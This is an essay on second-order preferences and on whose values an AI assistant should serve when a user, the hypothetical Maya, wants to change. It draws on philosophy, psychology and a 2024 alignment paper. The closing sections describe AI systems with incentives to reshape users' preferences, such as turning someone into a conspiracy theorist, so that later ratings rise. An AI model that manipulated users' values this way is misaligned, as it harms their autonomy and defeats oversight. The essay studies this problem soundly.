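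They also argue that the reversals were not just random, because people reversed more often on choices they found difficult or when they took more facts into account. But we would expect the same from someone with fixed values and a little random error, since a small error can change the answer when a choice is close. Sixty answers are also not many for estimating eight weights, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

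Instability made participants harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group, and its error rates for stable and unstable people differed by 5 points.

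Some of those extra errors are unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. In three of four tests, the networks also made more mistakes for the unstable group the further ahead they had to predict. This is more worrying for AI systems that learn preferences once and then keep using them. It would happen if people's values were changing, though growing fatigue could have a similar effect.

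The participants judged imaginary strangers over a week or two, and nobody asked them what kind of person they wanted to be themselves. The closest parallel in Maya's case is a choice between her two wishes. If she wants to be kind to her colleague about as much as she wants to beat him to the promotion, she might choose kindness on Monday and the promotion on Thursday, even though neither wish had changed.

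### What this implies about the wish to change

There is very little direct evidence on how long change goals last. The two-year German study and the 15-week study of weekly challenges recorded people's goals at the start, so they show how well those goals predicted later change, but not whether people still had them at the end.

The stability of traits is weak evidence that people's wishes about them last. If Maya stays blunt for twenty years, she will have a reason to want to be kinder that whole time, but her bluntness may stop bothering her after two years. How much people give is an even poorer guide to how long their wishes last, because a person can stay equally stingy for years and regret it only some of the time.

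Life goals are closer to change goals, because both are things people want. Their stability between 18 and 40 shows that people can hold on to wishes for a long time. But those goals concerned matters such as family, money, politics and religion. A person can work towards a family or a career through decisions that are hard to undo and that help to sustain the goal, while few decisions commit anyone to being kinder.

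It seems reasonable to expect strong, specific wishes to last longer than weak, general ones. If so, wishes to be kinder, which tend to be weaker than wishes to be calmer, would also be less stable. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating a standard change-goal questionnaire after a week, to estimate measurement error, and again after a year.

### Wishes that end because they came true

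A change goal depends both on the level a person is aiming for and on the level they think they have reached. Someone who has become as kind as they hoped to be no longer has that goal, so the wish to be kinder could turn out to be short-lived without people being fickle. The table shows how Maya's answers might change over a year, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | How kind she thinks she is | How kind she wants to be | Her wish |
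|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 7 | 2 more |
| A year later, if she has succeeded | 7 | 7 | No change |
| A year later, if she has given up | 5 | 5 | No change |
| A year later, if she has raised her target | 7 | 9 | 2 more |
| A year later, if she has become more self-critical | 4 | 7 | 3 more |

If a questionnaire asks only whether she wants to be kinder, she may give the same answer whether she has reached her target or given up on it. If she raises her target as fast as she improves, her wish will look stable, although she now wants to be a kinder person than the one she described a year before. If she becomes more self-critical, her wish will grow even though her target stays the same. Something like this may have happened in Thielmann and de Vries's study, where people with low honesty-humility wanted more of it after they had seen their scores.

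A wish for "more" of a trait, measured as the gap between the target and the trait, can also be less stable than either. Suppose that the target and the trait each have a retest correlation of 0.75 and vary equally between people. Suppose also that they correlate at 0.50, whether measured in the same year or in different years, because kind people, for example, tend to aim high. The retest correlation of the gap is then (0.75 + 0.75 − 0.50 − 0.50) / (2 − 2 × 0.50) = 0.50, because subtracting one from the other removes much of what stays the same and leaves the changes in both. These figures are invented, but they show why we cannot infer a stable wish from a stable personality, even for someone whose ideals are also stable.

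Some people may stop wishing to be kinder because they have become kinder, though how often people manage to change is uncertain. Any who do will lower the retest correlation of the wish. A researcher who found a low correlation would need to know whether the people who had lost the wish had also become kinder.

The decline in the importance people give their life goals between 18 and 40 is ambiguous in the same way. A person who rates having a family as less important at 40 than at 18 may have given up on having one, or may already have one.

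Maya's assistant could avoid some of this confusion by asking how kind she thinks she is and how kind she would like to be, rather than whether she wants to be kinder. If she says she no longer wants to change, it could ask whether she would mind going back to how she was a year ago. She would mind if she had succeeded, but probably not if she had lost interest. Her view of her progress may be wrong, so it would help to know whether her friends have noticed a difference. If her target has changed, the assistant also needs to know why. Whether the old target or the new one should count is a separate question.

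## Should a preference about one's preferences outrank the others?

A preference about one's own preferences deserves weight mainly when the person has good reasons for it, not just because it is about other preferences. Suppose Maya usually takes the credit for shared work but wishes she preferred to share it. Since the early 1970s, some philosophers have defended versions of the view that the wish is what she really wants and the credit-taking is a lapse. But people can form these second-order preferences without much thought or absorb them from others, and sometimes the impulse they want to be rid of is the better guide.

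### The willing and the unwilling addict

The modern debate began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He tries everything he can think of to resist, and fails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

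All of them take the drug, so an economist who knew only their choices would infer the same preference in each case. They differ in what Frankfurt calls second-order volitions, which are wants that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who would like to feel his patients' craving for a drug to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug himself. Maya would be like the doctor if she wanted to feel warmly towards her colleague and still take the credit.

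Frankfurt adds that people can want a particular desire to prevail only if they already have it. If Maya wants her generosity to prevail, she must already feel some pull towards sharing. Someone whose kind impulses keep losing to other desires and someone with no kind impulses could both tick "more agreeable" on a rating scale, and the scale would not distinguish them.

The unwilling addict takes sides with his desire to refrain, and by identifying with it he makes it more truly his own. He can then meaningfully say that his craving moves him against his will. If Maya is like him, her wish to share belongs to her in a way that her urge to take the credit does not. This argument is the main source of the idea that a second-order preference should outrank the others.

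But Frankfurt was explaining free will, not advising others on which of a person's desires to support, and he set no standard that a second-order volition has to meet. In a footnote, he allows that people may form these volitions capriciously and without any moral purpose. He also mentions people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. On his account, their wish to be nasty has the same standing as Maya's wish to be generous.

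People's preferences about their own preferences can also conflict. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict between second-order desires risks having no second-order volition. Some of Hudson's students wanted to be both more agreeable and more Machiavellian, and may have been in this position. Anyone trying to defer to these students' higher-order wishes would have found two that conflicted.

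### A ranking of rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a logical form in *Preference among Preferences*, which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, meaning statements about how things might be. "Maya prefers sharing to taking" is also a proposition, so she can rank it above or below others. Jeffrey's example is a smoker who prefers smoking (S) to abstaining (A) but would prefer to have the opposite preference:

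- S pref A
- (A pref S) pref (S pref A)

As in Maya's case, the two lines don't contradict each other.

The smoker's wish to prefer abstaining is still puzzling. If his preference for smoking already takes everything into account, including his lungs and his money, acquiring that new preference would lead him to do what he now ranks lower. Perhaps the change would bring other benefits, such as freedom from craving. Or perhaps "prefers smoking" only means that his desire to smoke is stronger, which leaves open what he thinks best. Maya's case is easier to understand in this second way, because she has a strong urge to take the credit but doesn't think that would be best.

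The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar structure by thinking about morality. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticizes the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you ill, and you feel better for helping to stop it, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't affect how well off you feel, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Economists commonly used a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, sense of duty and actual choices. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

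He proposed instead that people could have several rankings of their possible actions and then rank those rankings, which he called a meta-ranking. Suppose Maya can take sole credit for a report, share the credit, or give it all to her colleague.

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Take it | Share it | Give it away |
| Generous | Share it | Give it away | Take it |
| Self-effacing | Give it away | Share it | Take it |

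Maya acts on the selfish ranking but would rather act on the generous one. If her meta-ranking puts generous first, selfish second and self-effacing last, she would also rather be selfish than let people take advantage of her. A note that she "wants to be more generous" would omit this second preference, and an assistant that relied on the note might keep encouraging her to be more generous until she acted on the self-effacing ranking, which she likes least.

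Even three options have six possible strict rankings, and Maya could order those six in 720 ways. Nobody has an opinion about all of these. Sen expected most meta-rankings to be incomplete, so Maya can prefer the generous ranking to the selfish one and have no view on the rest.

Sen used meta-rankings chiefly to describe moral views, but noted that they could also express a wish to like vegetarian food more or enjoy smoking less. They can also express thrift. An essay published by AIER, an economics institute, imagines a shop that sells preferences, where a sensible person on a low income would choose a taste for wine coolers over one for champagne. Maya could likewise prefer the generous ranking for purely selfish reasons, at least while her colleague shares the credit too. If they both grab it, their manager may trust neither of them, whereas both would gain by sharing.

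### Why stop at the second order?

The best-known objection to Frankfurt is in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975), which argues that a second-order volition is simply another desire. If two of Maya's desires conflict and she adds a desire about which should win, she now has three desires, and it is unclear why the third should settle the conflict. She might not care whether her second-order desire prevails, just as the wanton addict doesn't care about his cravings.

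She might have a third-order desire, such as wanting to stop wishing she were generous because the wish only makes her feel guilty. If her second-order desire needs support from a third-order one to have authority, the third-order desire needs support from a fourth, and so on without end. If a desire at some level can have authority without support from above, we need to know why a first-order desire couldn't have it too.

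Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He wrote that common sense or fatigue usually stops people from forming desires of ever higher orders, and that they can also stop for a good reason. When a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary if it only meant refusing to go on. But if the commitment settles the question, he argued, the orders hardly matter, because people can commit themselves to a course of action without first forming a desire about their desires.

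Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, presents it as a direct response to Watson's criticism. Frankfurt's essay compares identification with checking a sum, which a person could go on doing forever. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the person decides that no further checking is warranted, but need not believe that every future check would agree. The decision isn't arbitrary if nothing about the answer still bothers them.

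In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's own attitudes, which means having no active wish to change them. Because this satisfaction is not a further attitude, it needs no endorsement from a higher level. Maya could be wholehearted about sharing and still feel tempted to take the credit, as long as she had no doubt about which desire she sided with. The philosopher Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's central question has changed here, from how higher-order desires relate to lower ones to which of the higher-order elements a person identifies with.

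This does stop the regress, but people can be wholehearted about almost anything, and a contented bully may have fewer doubts than Maya. People can also become wholehearted because someone else has removed their doubts. In his introduction to the 1982 anthology, Watson raises the possibility that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth to like their lives, have effective second-order volitions. An assistant that flattered Maya until she stopped questioning herself would make her more wholehearted without making her more likely to be right.

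Inner harmony is also not obviously worth aiming for. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the view that a unified self is psychologically healthy and that a consistent will is the ethical ideal. If Maya owes something to both her colleague and her own career, feeling torn may be the accurate response. Wholeheartedness would also help little in practice with most wishes to be kinder, since these tend to be weak.

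In his later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) gives reason and love the leading role in how people decide what to do. He says that both motivate people decisively and strictly limit what they can do. On that view, Maya's wish has authority because of how much she cares about what lies behind it, and whether it is a preference about her other preferences matters far less.

### Values instead of levels

Watson's own proposal separates valuing something from merely desiring it, and doesn't sort desires into levels. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in the injury, even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that the person would put forward, when calm and free of self-deception, as making up a good and defensible life. Together with beliefs about the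 facts, these values lead to judgements about what to do. People act freely to the extent that these judgements determine what they do.

Watson reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. He thinks people usually start by asking which action is most worth doing, and only then want the corresponding desire to guide what they do. Maya might notice that her colleague wrote half the report, conclude that sharing the credit is fair, and therefore want to act on her generous impulse. Her second-order preference is then a by-product of her judgement about fairness. If she discovered that he had copied his half from someone else, she would no longer think sharing the credit was fair, and her wish to act on the impulse should disappear too. An assistant would learn more from asking why she wants to be generous than from establishing that the wish is second-order.

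The account also explains how people can mistake a strong feeling for a value. Watson notes that some desires affect what a person judges worthwhile, but only while they last. On Thursday, with the promotion close, beating her colleague may seem to Maya the most worthwhile thing she could do, though she didn't think so last week and won't next week. Her wish on Monday may also be a passing feeling.

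Upbringing can produce a similar illusion. Watson describes a person who has learned to think of divorce as wicked, and who still feels averse to it despite seeing no justification for staying married. Such attitudes resemble values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they go against them. A woman brought up to be obliging may say, every time she has been blunt, that she wants to be kinder, although when calm she thinks she gives in far too often. Watson would not count her wish to be kinder as one of her values.

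Watson's view has trouble accounting for people who commit themselves fully to something they don't think best. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he conceded that a person may fully embrace a course of action, for instance because it is thrilling, without judging it good. Frankfurt, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes report, insisted that people can identify with desires they think trivial or don't approve of. Watson's account also fails to rule out indoctrination, as he admitted in the 1982 introduction, since a regime that can instil second-order volitions can also instil values.

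### When the impulse is better than the principle

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, a runaway slave, travel down the Mississippi, and his conscience torments him for it. Huck has been raised to believe that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner, and Jim's owner never did him any harm. He sets off to report Jim, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. He then decides he is too weak to do right and might as well stop trying.

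Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), reads the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who in Bennett's view felt some sympathy for his victims but overrode it to follow his principles. Bennett concludes that people should keep checking their principles against their sympathies, although sympathy can also be mistaken.

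Huck's position is much like the unwilling addict's. He disapproves of the impulse that moves him to protect Jim, and would rather be a boy who could turn Jim in. A friend who believed that second-order preferences should always prevail would have helped Huck turn him in.

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves more credit than Bennett gives him. On the raft, Huck comes to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears like his own. His reluctance to betray Jim is therefore a response to good reasons that he can't state, and he is wrong to call it weakness. If Arpaly is right, a person's impulses can be a more accurate reflection of what they have noticed than their considered opinions are.

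Frankfurt could accept all this, because he claimed that second-order volitions make certain desires more fully a person's own, not that they make those desires better. The example is a stronger objection to the argument that, because Maya's second-order wish is more her own, others should help her fulfil it.

People can make Huck's mistake outside slave societies too. A hypothetical manager, Daniel, has gathered from business biographies that good leaders are ruthless. He decides to dismiss an employee whose work has slipped since her husband fell ill, but then finds himself giving her another three months. Annoyed at his softness, he asks an AI assistant to help him toughen up. On the hierarchical view, his softness is like a craving, and the assistant should help him overcome it. But he may have relented because he noticed, without putting it into words, that she did excellent work for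 years and will probably do so again.

Daniel's impulse could also be mistaken. Her colleagues may be exhausted from covering for her, or he may give extra time only to employees he likes. To find out, someone would have to ask him what he expects ruthlessness to achieve and what stopped him that day. His answers could support either desire, and the fact that one desire is about the other would not affect which one they support.

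### Wishes under ideal conditions

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. On his account, something really is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible what it would be like.

This account handles Huck better than Frankfurt's. Before the journey, Huck had never imagined slavery from Jim's side. If he had fully imagined it, he would probably have stopped wishing he could turn Jim in. Daniel, too, may so far have imagined only the admiration he expects to win. To imagine the consequences fully, he would also have to picture the employee telling her husband the news, and the years of working with people who no longer tell him when something has gone wrong.

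It is hard to say exactly what the ideal conditions are. Murphy (1999) shows that several philosophers who define a person's good by what that person would want under such conditions disagree about what the conditions are. For Richard Brandt, a desire is irrational if it can't survive clear and repeated judgements about established facts. Daniel's wish might pass this test, since he could know every fact about his employee and remain unmoved. Peter Railton asks what a person would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. This standard is closer to Lewis's and more demanding than Brandt's.

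Imagining more does not always improve a person's judgement. Someone who vividly imagines cruelty for long enough may be sickened by it, get used to it, or start to enjoy it. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raises a related problem about comparing whole lives. Suppose Daniel imagines a ruthless life and then a gentle one. The first may affect his view of the second, so he might have reached a different verdict in the opposite order. If he forgets each life before he imagines the next, he can't easily compare them. We could rule out any order that would lead him to admire cruelty, but then we would be relying on our own view of cruelty instead of his wishes.

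A more modest approach asks only that a person's attitudes fit together. Economists use "purified" preferences when they suspect that someone's choices contain errors. *The Econ within or the Econ above* identifies these with the preferences the person would have if they met the requirements of structural rationality, such as not ranking things in a circle. This avoids speculation about what people would feel after very demanding exercises of imagination. But each of the three rankings in Maya's table is internally consistent, so she cannot use this approach to choose among them.

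### Whose true self?

Many people would say that the real Maya is the one who wants to be kind. Psychological experiments suggest that they would say this because they approve of kindness.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three such studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first, participants read about other people's behaviour and judged how far it came from the person's "true self". They were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study found the same effect, and also that the judgements depended on participants' own moral values, so people with different political views located the true self in different places. The third compared behaviour that came from a person's beliefs with behaviour that came from feelings. In both cases, participants still tended to see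 the true self in what they thought was good.

These observers were not applying Frankfurt's rule, or they would have sided with what the person endorsed on reflection, whether or not they themselves approved of it. They did not generally trust gut feelings either. A modern reader tends to think that the true Huck is the boy who lied to save Jim, while a slave owner of the time might have said that the true Huck was the boy with the troubled conscience, who lied in a moment of weakness.

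Anyone who finds Maya's kind wish more authentic should therefore be suspicious of that impression. A simple check is to swap the contents of her requests, so that she asks on Monday for help in becoming tougher and on Thursday for help with a gentle note to her colleague. A reader who now thinks Thursday's message shows the real Maya is responding to the kindness, since the level of the wish and the order of the messages would both favour Monday's.

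The experiments show that observers' sense of what is authentic is poor evidence, because it follows the observers' own values. They don't show that the kind wish is inauthentic, or that there is no true self. There may be good moral reasons to help with kindness more readily than with ruthlessness, but a designer who builds an assistant on those reasons should defend them as moral reasons, and not claim to have discovered what users want deep down.

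### Preferences over preferences in economics

Behavioural economists often find that people's choices conflict, and commonly treat one of the conflicting choices as a mistake. Ferreira (2017), in *Conflicted Individuals*, reviews an alternative in which people have preferences over their own preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes two ways of representing such a person. In one, the person alternates between several preferences tied to different roles or goals. In the other, the person has a single preference that changes with experience. In both cases, the person may or may not identify with these shifts. Maya, for example, could be warm with friends and sharp with rivals, and either be content with that or hate it. An economist who tried to "correct" her choices would help her only if she hated it.

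Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, offers a precise model. He starts from the idea that people care about what they willingly give up, as well as about what they get. The value of choosing option x from a menu A is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v scores each option by the ranking the person thinks they ideally ought to have, and r(A) is a reference option from the same menu, against which they judge their choice. A positive value corresponds to something like pride and a negative one to guilt. If the menu has only one option, that option is its own reference and the value is zero, because the person had no alternative and so earns no praise or blame.

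Suppose that in Maya's ideal ranking, taking sole credit scores 0 and sharing it scores 6, and that she expects herself to be selfish. Later she thinks of a way to expand the report that would earn both of them more than either earlier option, and this scores 10 in her ideal ranking. The figures are invented, but the pattern follows one of Ji's examples.

| Options open to Maya | Her choice | Reference | Value of the act of choosing |
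|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | Share | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Take, share | Share | Take | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Take, share | Take | Take | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Take, share, expand | Expand | Expand | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Take, share, expand | Share | Expand | 6 − 10 = −4 |

Maya can be proud of sharing when the alternative was to take everything. Once she can expand the report, expanding it is both the ideal choice and the obvious one, so she gives up nothing she wanted. She can now get the best outcome, but she loses the chance to make a choice she can be proud of. This is why, in Ji's model, a person may be better off in one respect without their best option.

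The reference also depends on a person's attitude to choice. For some people, the reference is always the ideal option, so they can feel guilt but never pride and would rather not have to choose. The participants who paid a dollar to leave the sharing game in Dana, Cain and Dawes's experiment behaved a little like this, though it seems mostly for a different reason.

Ji treats preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. He distinguishes this from caring about underlying desires with the example of Amy, who comes home to dirty dishes. She may be upset because the dishes are dirty, because her husband decided not to wash them, or because she knows he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. Ji's model covers the husband's decision but not his dislike of washing dishes. Under this model, Maya would score as highly for sharing the credit grudgingly as for sharing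 it gladly, but many people who want to be kinder want to be glad to do it.

Testing such a model is difficult because people usually care about outcomes as well. Ji suggests an experiment in which participants choose who will divide a sum of money with them, after seeing how each candidate treated other people in the past. Participants who rank the candidates would also be ranking the preferences revealed by those past choices, so researchers could check whether the rankings have the structure the model requires. But a participant who picks the most generous candidate may only want more money and have no wish to be generous.

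The model also does not specify how much weight Maya's ideal ranking should get relative to the ranking she acts on. Ji argues that someone designing a policy on her behalf could not settle this even with full knowledge of both rankings, because the designer also has higher-order preferences, which can influence the design.

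## Which self should decide when acting on a preference changes the person?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's present or future self should decide, and researchers who modelled the problem mathematically found a flaw in every rule they compared. A fairly defensible rule is that the person should approve of a change both before and after it. This rule doesn't favour kindness over cunning, but it can fail if the system has manipulated the person into approving.

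When an assistant books Maya a flight, she has the same tastes when she takes it as when she asked for it. But if the assistant helps her become kinder or more cunning, the changed Maya will judge the result. A kinder Maya might be grateful for help that a more cunning Maya would call a disaster, and vice versa.

Some changes of preference are less troublesome. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who plans to spend five minutes on social media but, once logged on, wants to stay for thirty. The new preference disappears when he logs off, so most people side with the earlier one. If he adopts a child, he may come to value time with the child above time with his friends for the rest of his life, and it is much less obvious that his earlier preference should take priority. A lasting change in how kind or cunning Maya is would be more like the change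 that follows adopting a child.

### Three possible lives

Suppose Maya rates possible lives from 0 to 10, and we could ask the people she might become to rate them too. All the figures are invented.

| Life | Rated by Maya now | Rated by a kinder Maya | Rated by a more cunning Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying as she is | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Becoming kinder | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Becoming more cunning | 3 | 1 | 9 |

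An assistant that chose the outcome Maya now judges best would help her become kinder. One that maximised her later satisfaction would compare how each version of Maya rates her own life (6, 7 and 9) and make her more cunning, although she now dislikes the idea.

People face similar choices without AI. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people often take on the values of their workplace, and as a police officer she would probably come to value conformity more. She might then be slightly happier with her job than she would have been in conservation. If only later satisfaction counts, she should join the police whatever she values now.

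Maximising later satisfaction also requires comparing scores given by different possible selves. A more cunning Maya might rate her life 9 because it is going well, or because she rates everything highly. By contrast, when a kinder Maya rates her new life 7 and her old life 5, the same self gives both scores.

### Can Maya know what she is choosing?

The table assumes that Maya can predict how she would feel as someone she has never been. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people cannot do this for some of life's biggest choices. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) illustrates the problem with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. Every vampire you ask recommends it, including a friend who used to find the idea of drinking blood disgusting. But you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and the bite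 may have changed what the vampires want.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also deeply changes what you care about. Having a child or joining the military can do both. Bykvist (2015) summarises her answer in a review titled *Transformative Experience*, saying that you can choose such an experience rationally only if you value discovering what it is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. This doesn't help Maya much, since she would discover something whichever option she chose.

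Pettigrew replies in *Transformative experience and decision theory* that decision theory can be reformulated to meet Paul's challenge. In his book, a possible state of the world includes the values the person would have in it, so Maya can be uncertain about her future ratings just as she is about the weather. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that a kinder Maya would rate her life 8 and a 30% chance that she would rate it 4, she can use the average, 6.8. She could base these chances on other people's reports. Paul thinks such reports are of limited use, because other people can tell Maya what a change was like for them but not what it will be like for her.

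Maya is probably better placed to decide than someone considering becoming a vampire. She has been patient on good days and sly on bad ones, so she has some experience of both. She can also change gradually. An encyclopedia entry on *Transformative Experience* makes a similar point about love, which can transform people even though no single coffee or dinner does.

Gradual change is also risky, because Maya's standards may change along with her. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending more time with her would make his preferences more like hers. But if they became more frivolous than hers, he might no longer want to turn back. After each step he could approve of the next, even if he would originally have hated where he ended up.

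In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard is more hopeful about gradual change. She argues that people can rationally work towards values they don't yet fully hold. A student might take a music class to learn to appreciate music that still bores her. She has some sense that it is worth appreciating, and knows that she will understand why only if she succeeds. Maya might begin asking colleagues about their lives because she read that she should, while sensing that there is a better reason. On this view, a future, kinder Maya's judgement has some authority because the present Maya is trying to learn to judge the same way.

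Learning to see something's value can feel much like being deceived about it. Someone who joins a group of swindlers may be clumsy at first, sense that a good con has something admirable in it, and later feel that they finally understand what that is. Before Maya can rely on a future self's better understanding, she needs some reason to think that what this self values is worth valuing.

### Averaging the selves

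Pettigrew's own solution takes every self's values into account. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. When the present self makes a decision, the value of each outcome is a weighted average of the values the different selves give it.

Consider just the present Maya, with weight w, and the Maya who would result from the choice, with weight 1 − w:

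- Becoming kinder scores 8w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + w.
- Becoming more cunning scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.
- Staying as she is scores 6, since the two selves are the same.

Kindness scores highest whenever w is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. With equal weights, kindness scores 7.5 and the other two options score 6 each.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories and values. We should also give weight to past selves whose sacrifices we now benefit from. A more cunning Maya would probably share fewer of the present Maya's values than a kinder Maya would, so the more cunning Maya's 9 should count for less.

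In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Susanne Burri (2022) objects that the theory offers little practical guidance, because rationality hardly constrains how much weight each self gets. In her example, Fernando can commit now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to his present self favours the charity, which seems a good result. But Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, and for her the same weights would favour the portraits.

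Burri thinks it would be reasonable to give Fernanda's retired self more weight because its values are morally better, and Pettigrew's theory allows this. An assistant could similarly give extra weight to a kinder Maya. But the assistant would then be deciding by moral judgement, and the average would only express that judgement.

### When an AI system can change the scores

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem into the mathematics that researchers use to design AI systems. The paper begins with the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The model consists of possible states of the world, possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. A policy specifies how the agent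 acts in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, including their values, moods and beliefs. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probability of what happens next becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which means the chance that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can therefore change both the world and the person who is scoring it. In Maya's table, each column stands for a different θ. The total score is undefined until someone decides which column to use at each step.

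The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Maya's situation is ambiguous because her ratings favour kindness now but would favour cunning if she became more cunning.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores 100. If the system scores each moment by how Bob feels at that moment, converting him is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

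The same thing can happen to Maya. Suppose any change takes a month, and she judges that month by her old standards. The table adds up her monthly ratings.

| Months the system plans for | Staying as she is | Becoming kinder | Becoming more cunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| 12 | 72 | 85 | 102 |

A system that plans for up to three months would help her become kinder, while one that plans for four or more would make her cunning. But planning for shorter periods isn't a general solution. Clickbait, for example, scores well immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead is more likely to avoid it.

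### Eight rules for choosing whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of what an aligned system should optimise. The table applies them to Maya, assuming she would stay the same if the system did nothing.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What the system helps Maya become | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment | More cunning, if it plans for four months or more | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
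| Final reward | Whoever she is at the end | More cunning | Rewards any influence that wins her over |
| Initial reward | Maya now | Kinder | Can hold her to outdated wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | Whoever she would have been without the system | Kinder | Can't help her improve her values beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment, but the system may not affect how she changes | Neither | Too timid |
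| Myopic reward | Whoever she is now, one step at a time | Kinder | Ignores later effects |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone must decide which self is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Neither | Often too timid |

Real-time and final reward give a system the clearest incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues think training recommender systems on clicks resembles using real-time reward. They compare the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge finished answers, to using final reward.

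Relying on the person's initial preferences can trap them, though it may seem safer. A system that learned what Bob wanted while he was a conspiracy theorist would try to renew his interest in conspiracy theories whenever it faded. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every later moment −10. Using the preferences he would have had without the system, or those of a self the designer prefers, can have the same effect.

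Constrained real-time reward avoids influence by forbidding the system to change how a person's preferences develop. In most of the researchers' examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing. It would also rule out coaching and therapy, where clients want to be influenced.

ParetoUD allows some influence. It accepts only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name), meaning at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From these, the system picks a policy for which any alternative that scores higher on one reward function scores lower on another.

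This rule doesn't let the assistant help Maya become kinder, because a more cunning Maya would rate that life 2 and her old life 4. It seems odd to give a veto to someone who may never exist. If Maya could no longer become more cunning, the veto would disappear and the assistant could help her become kinder, though nothing about kindness would have changed.

### Approval before and after

A less strict rule would require only that the present Maya and the Maya who would result from the change both prefer the new life to the old one. Becoming kinder passes, since Maya now rates it 8 against 6 for staying the same, and a kinder Maya would rate her new life 7 and her old one 5. Becoming more cunning fails because Maya now rates it only 3.

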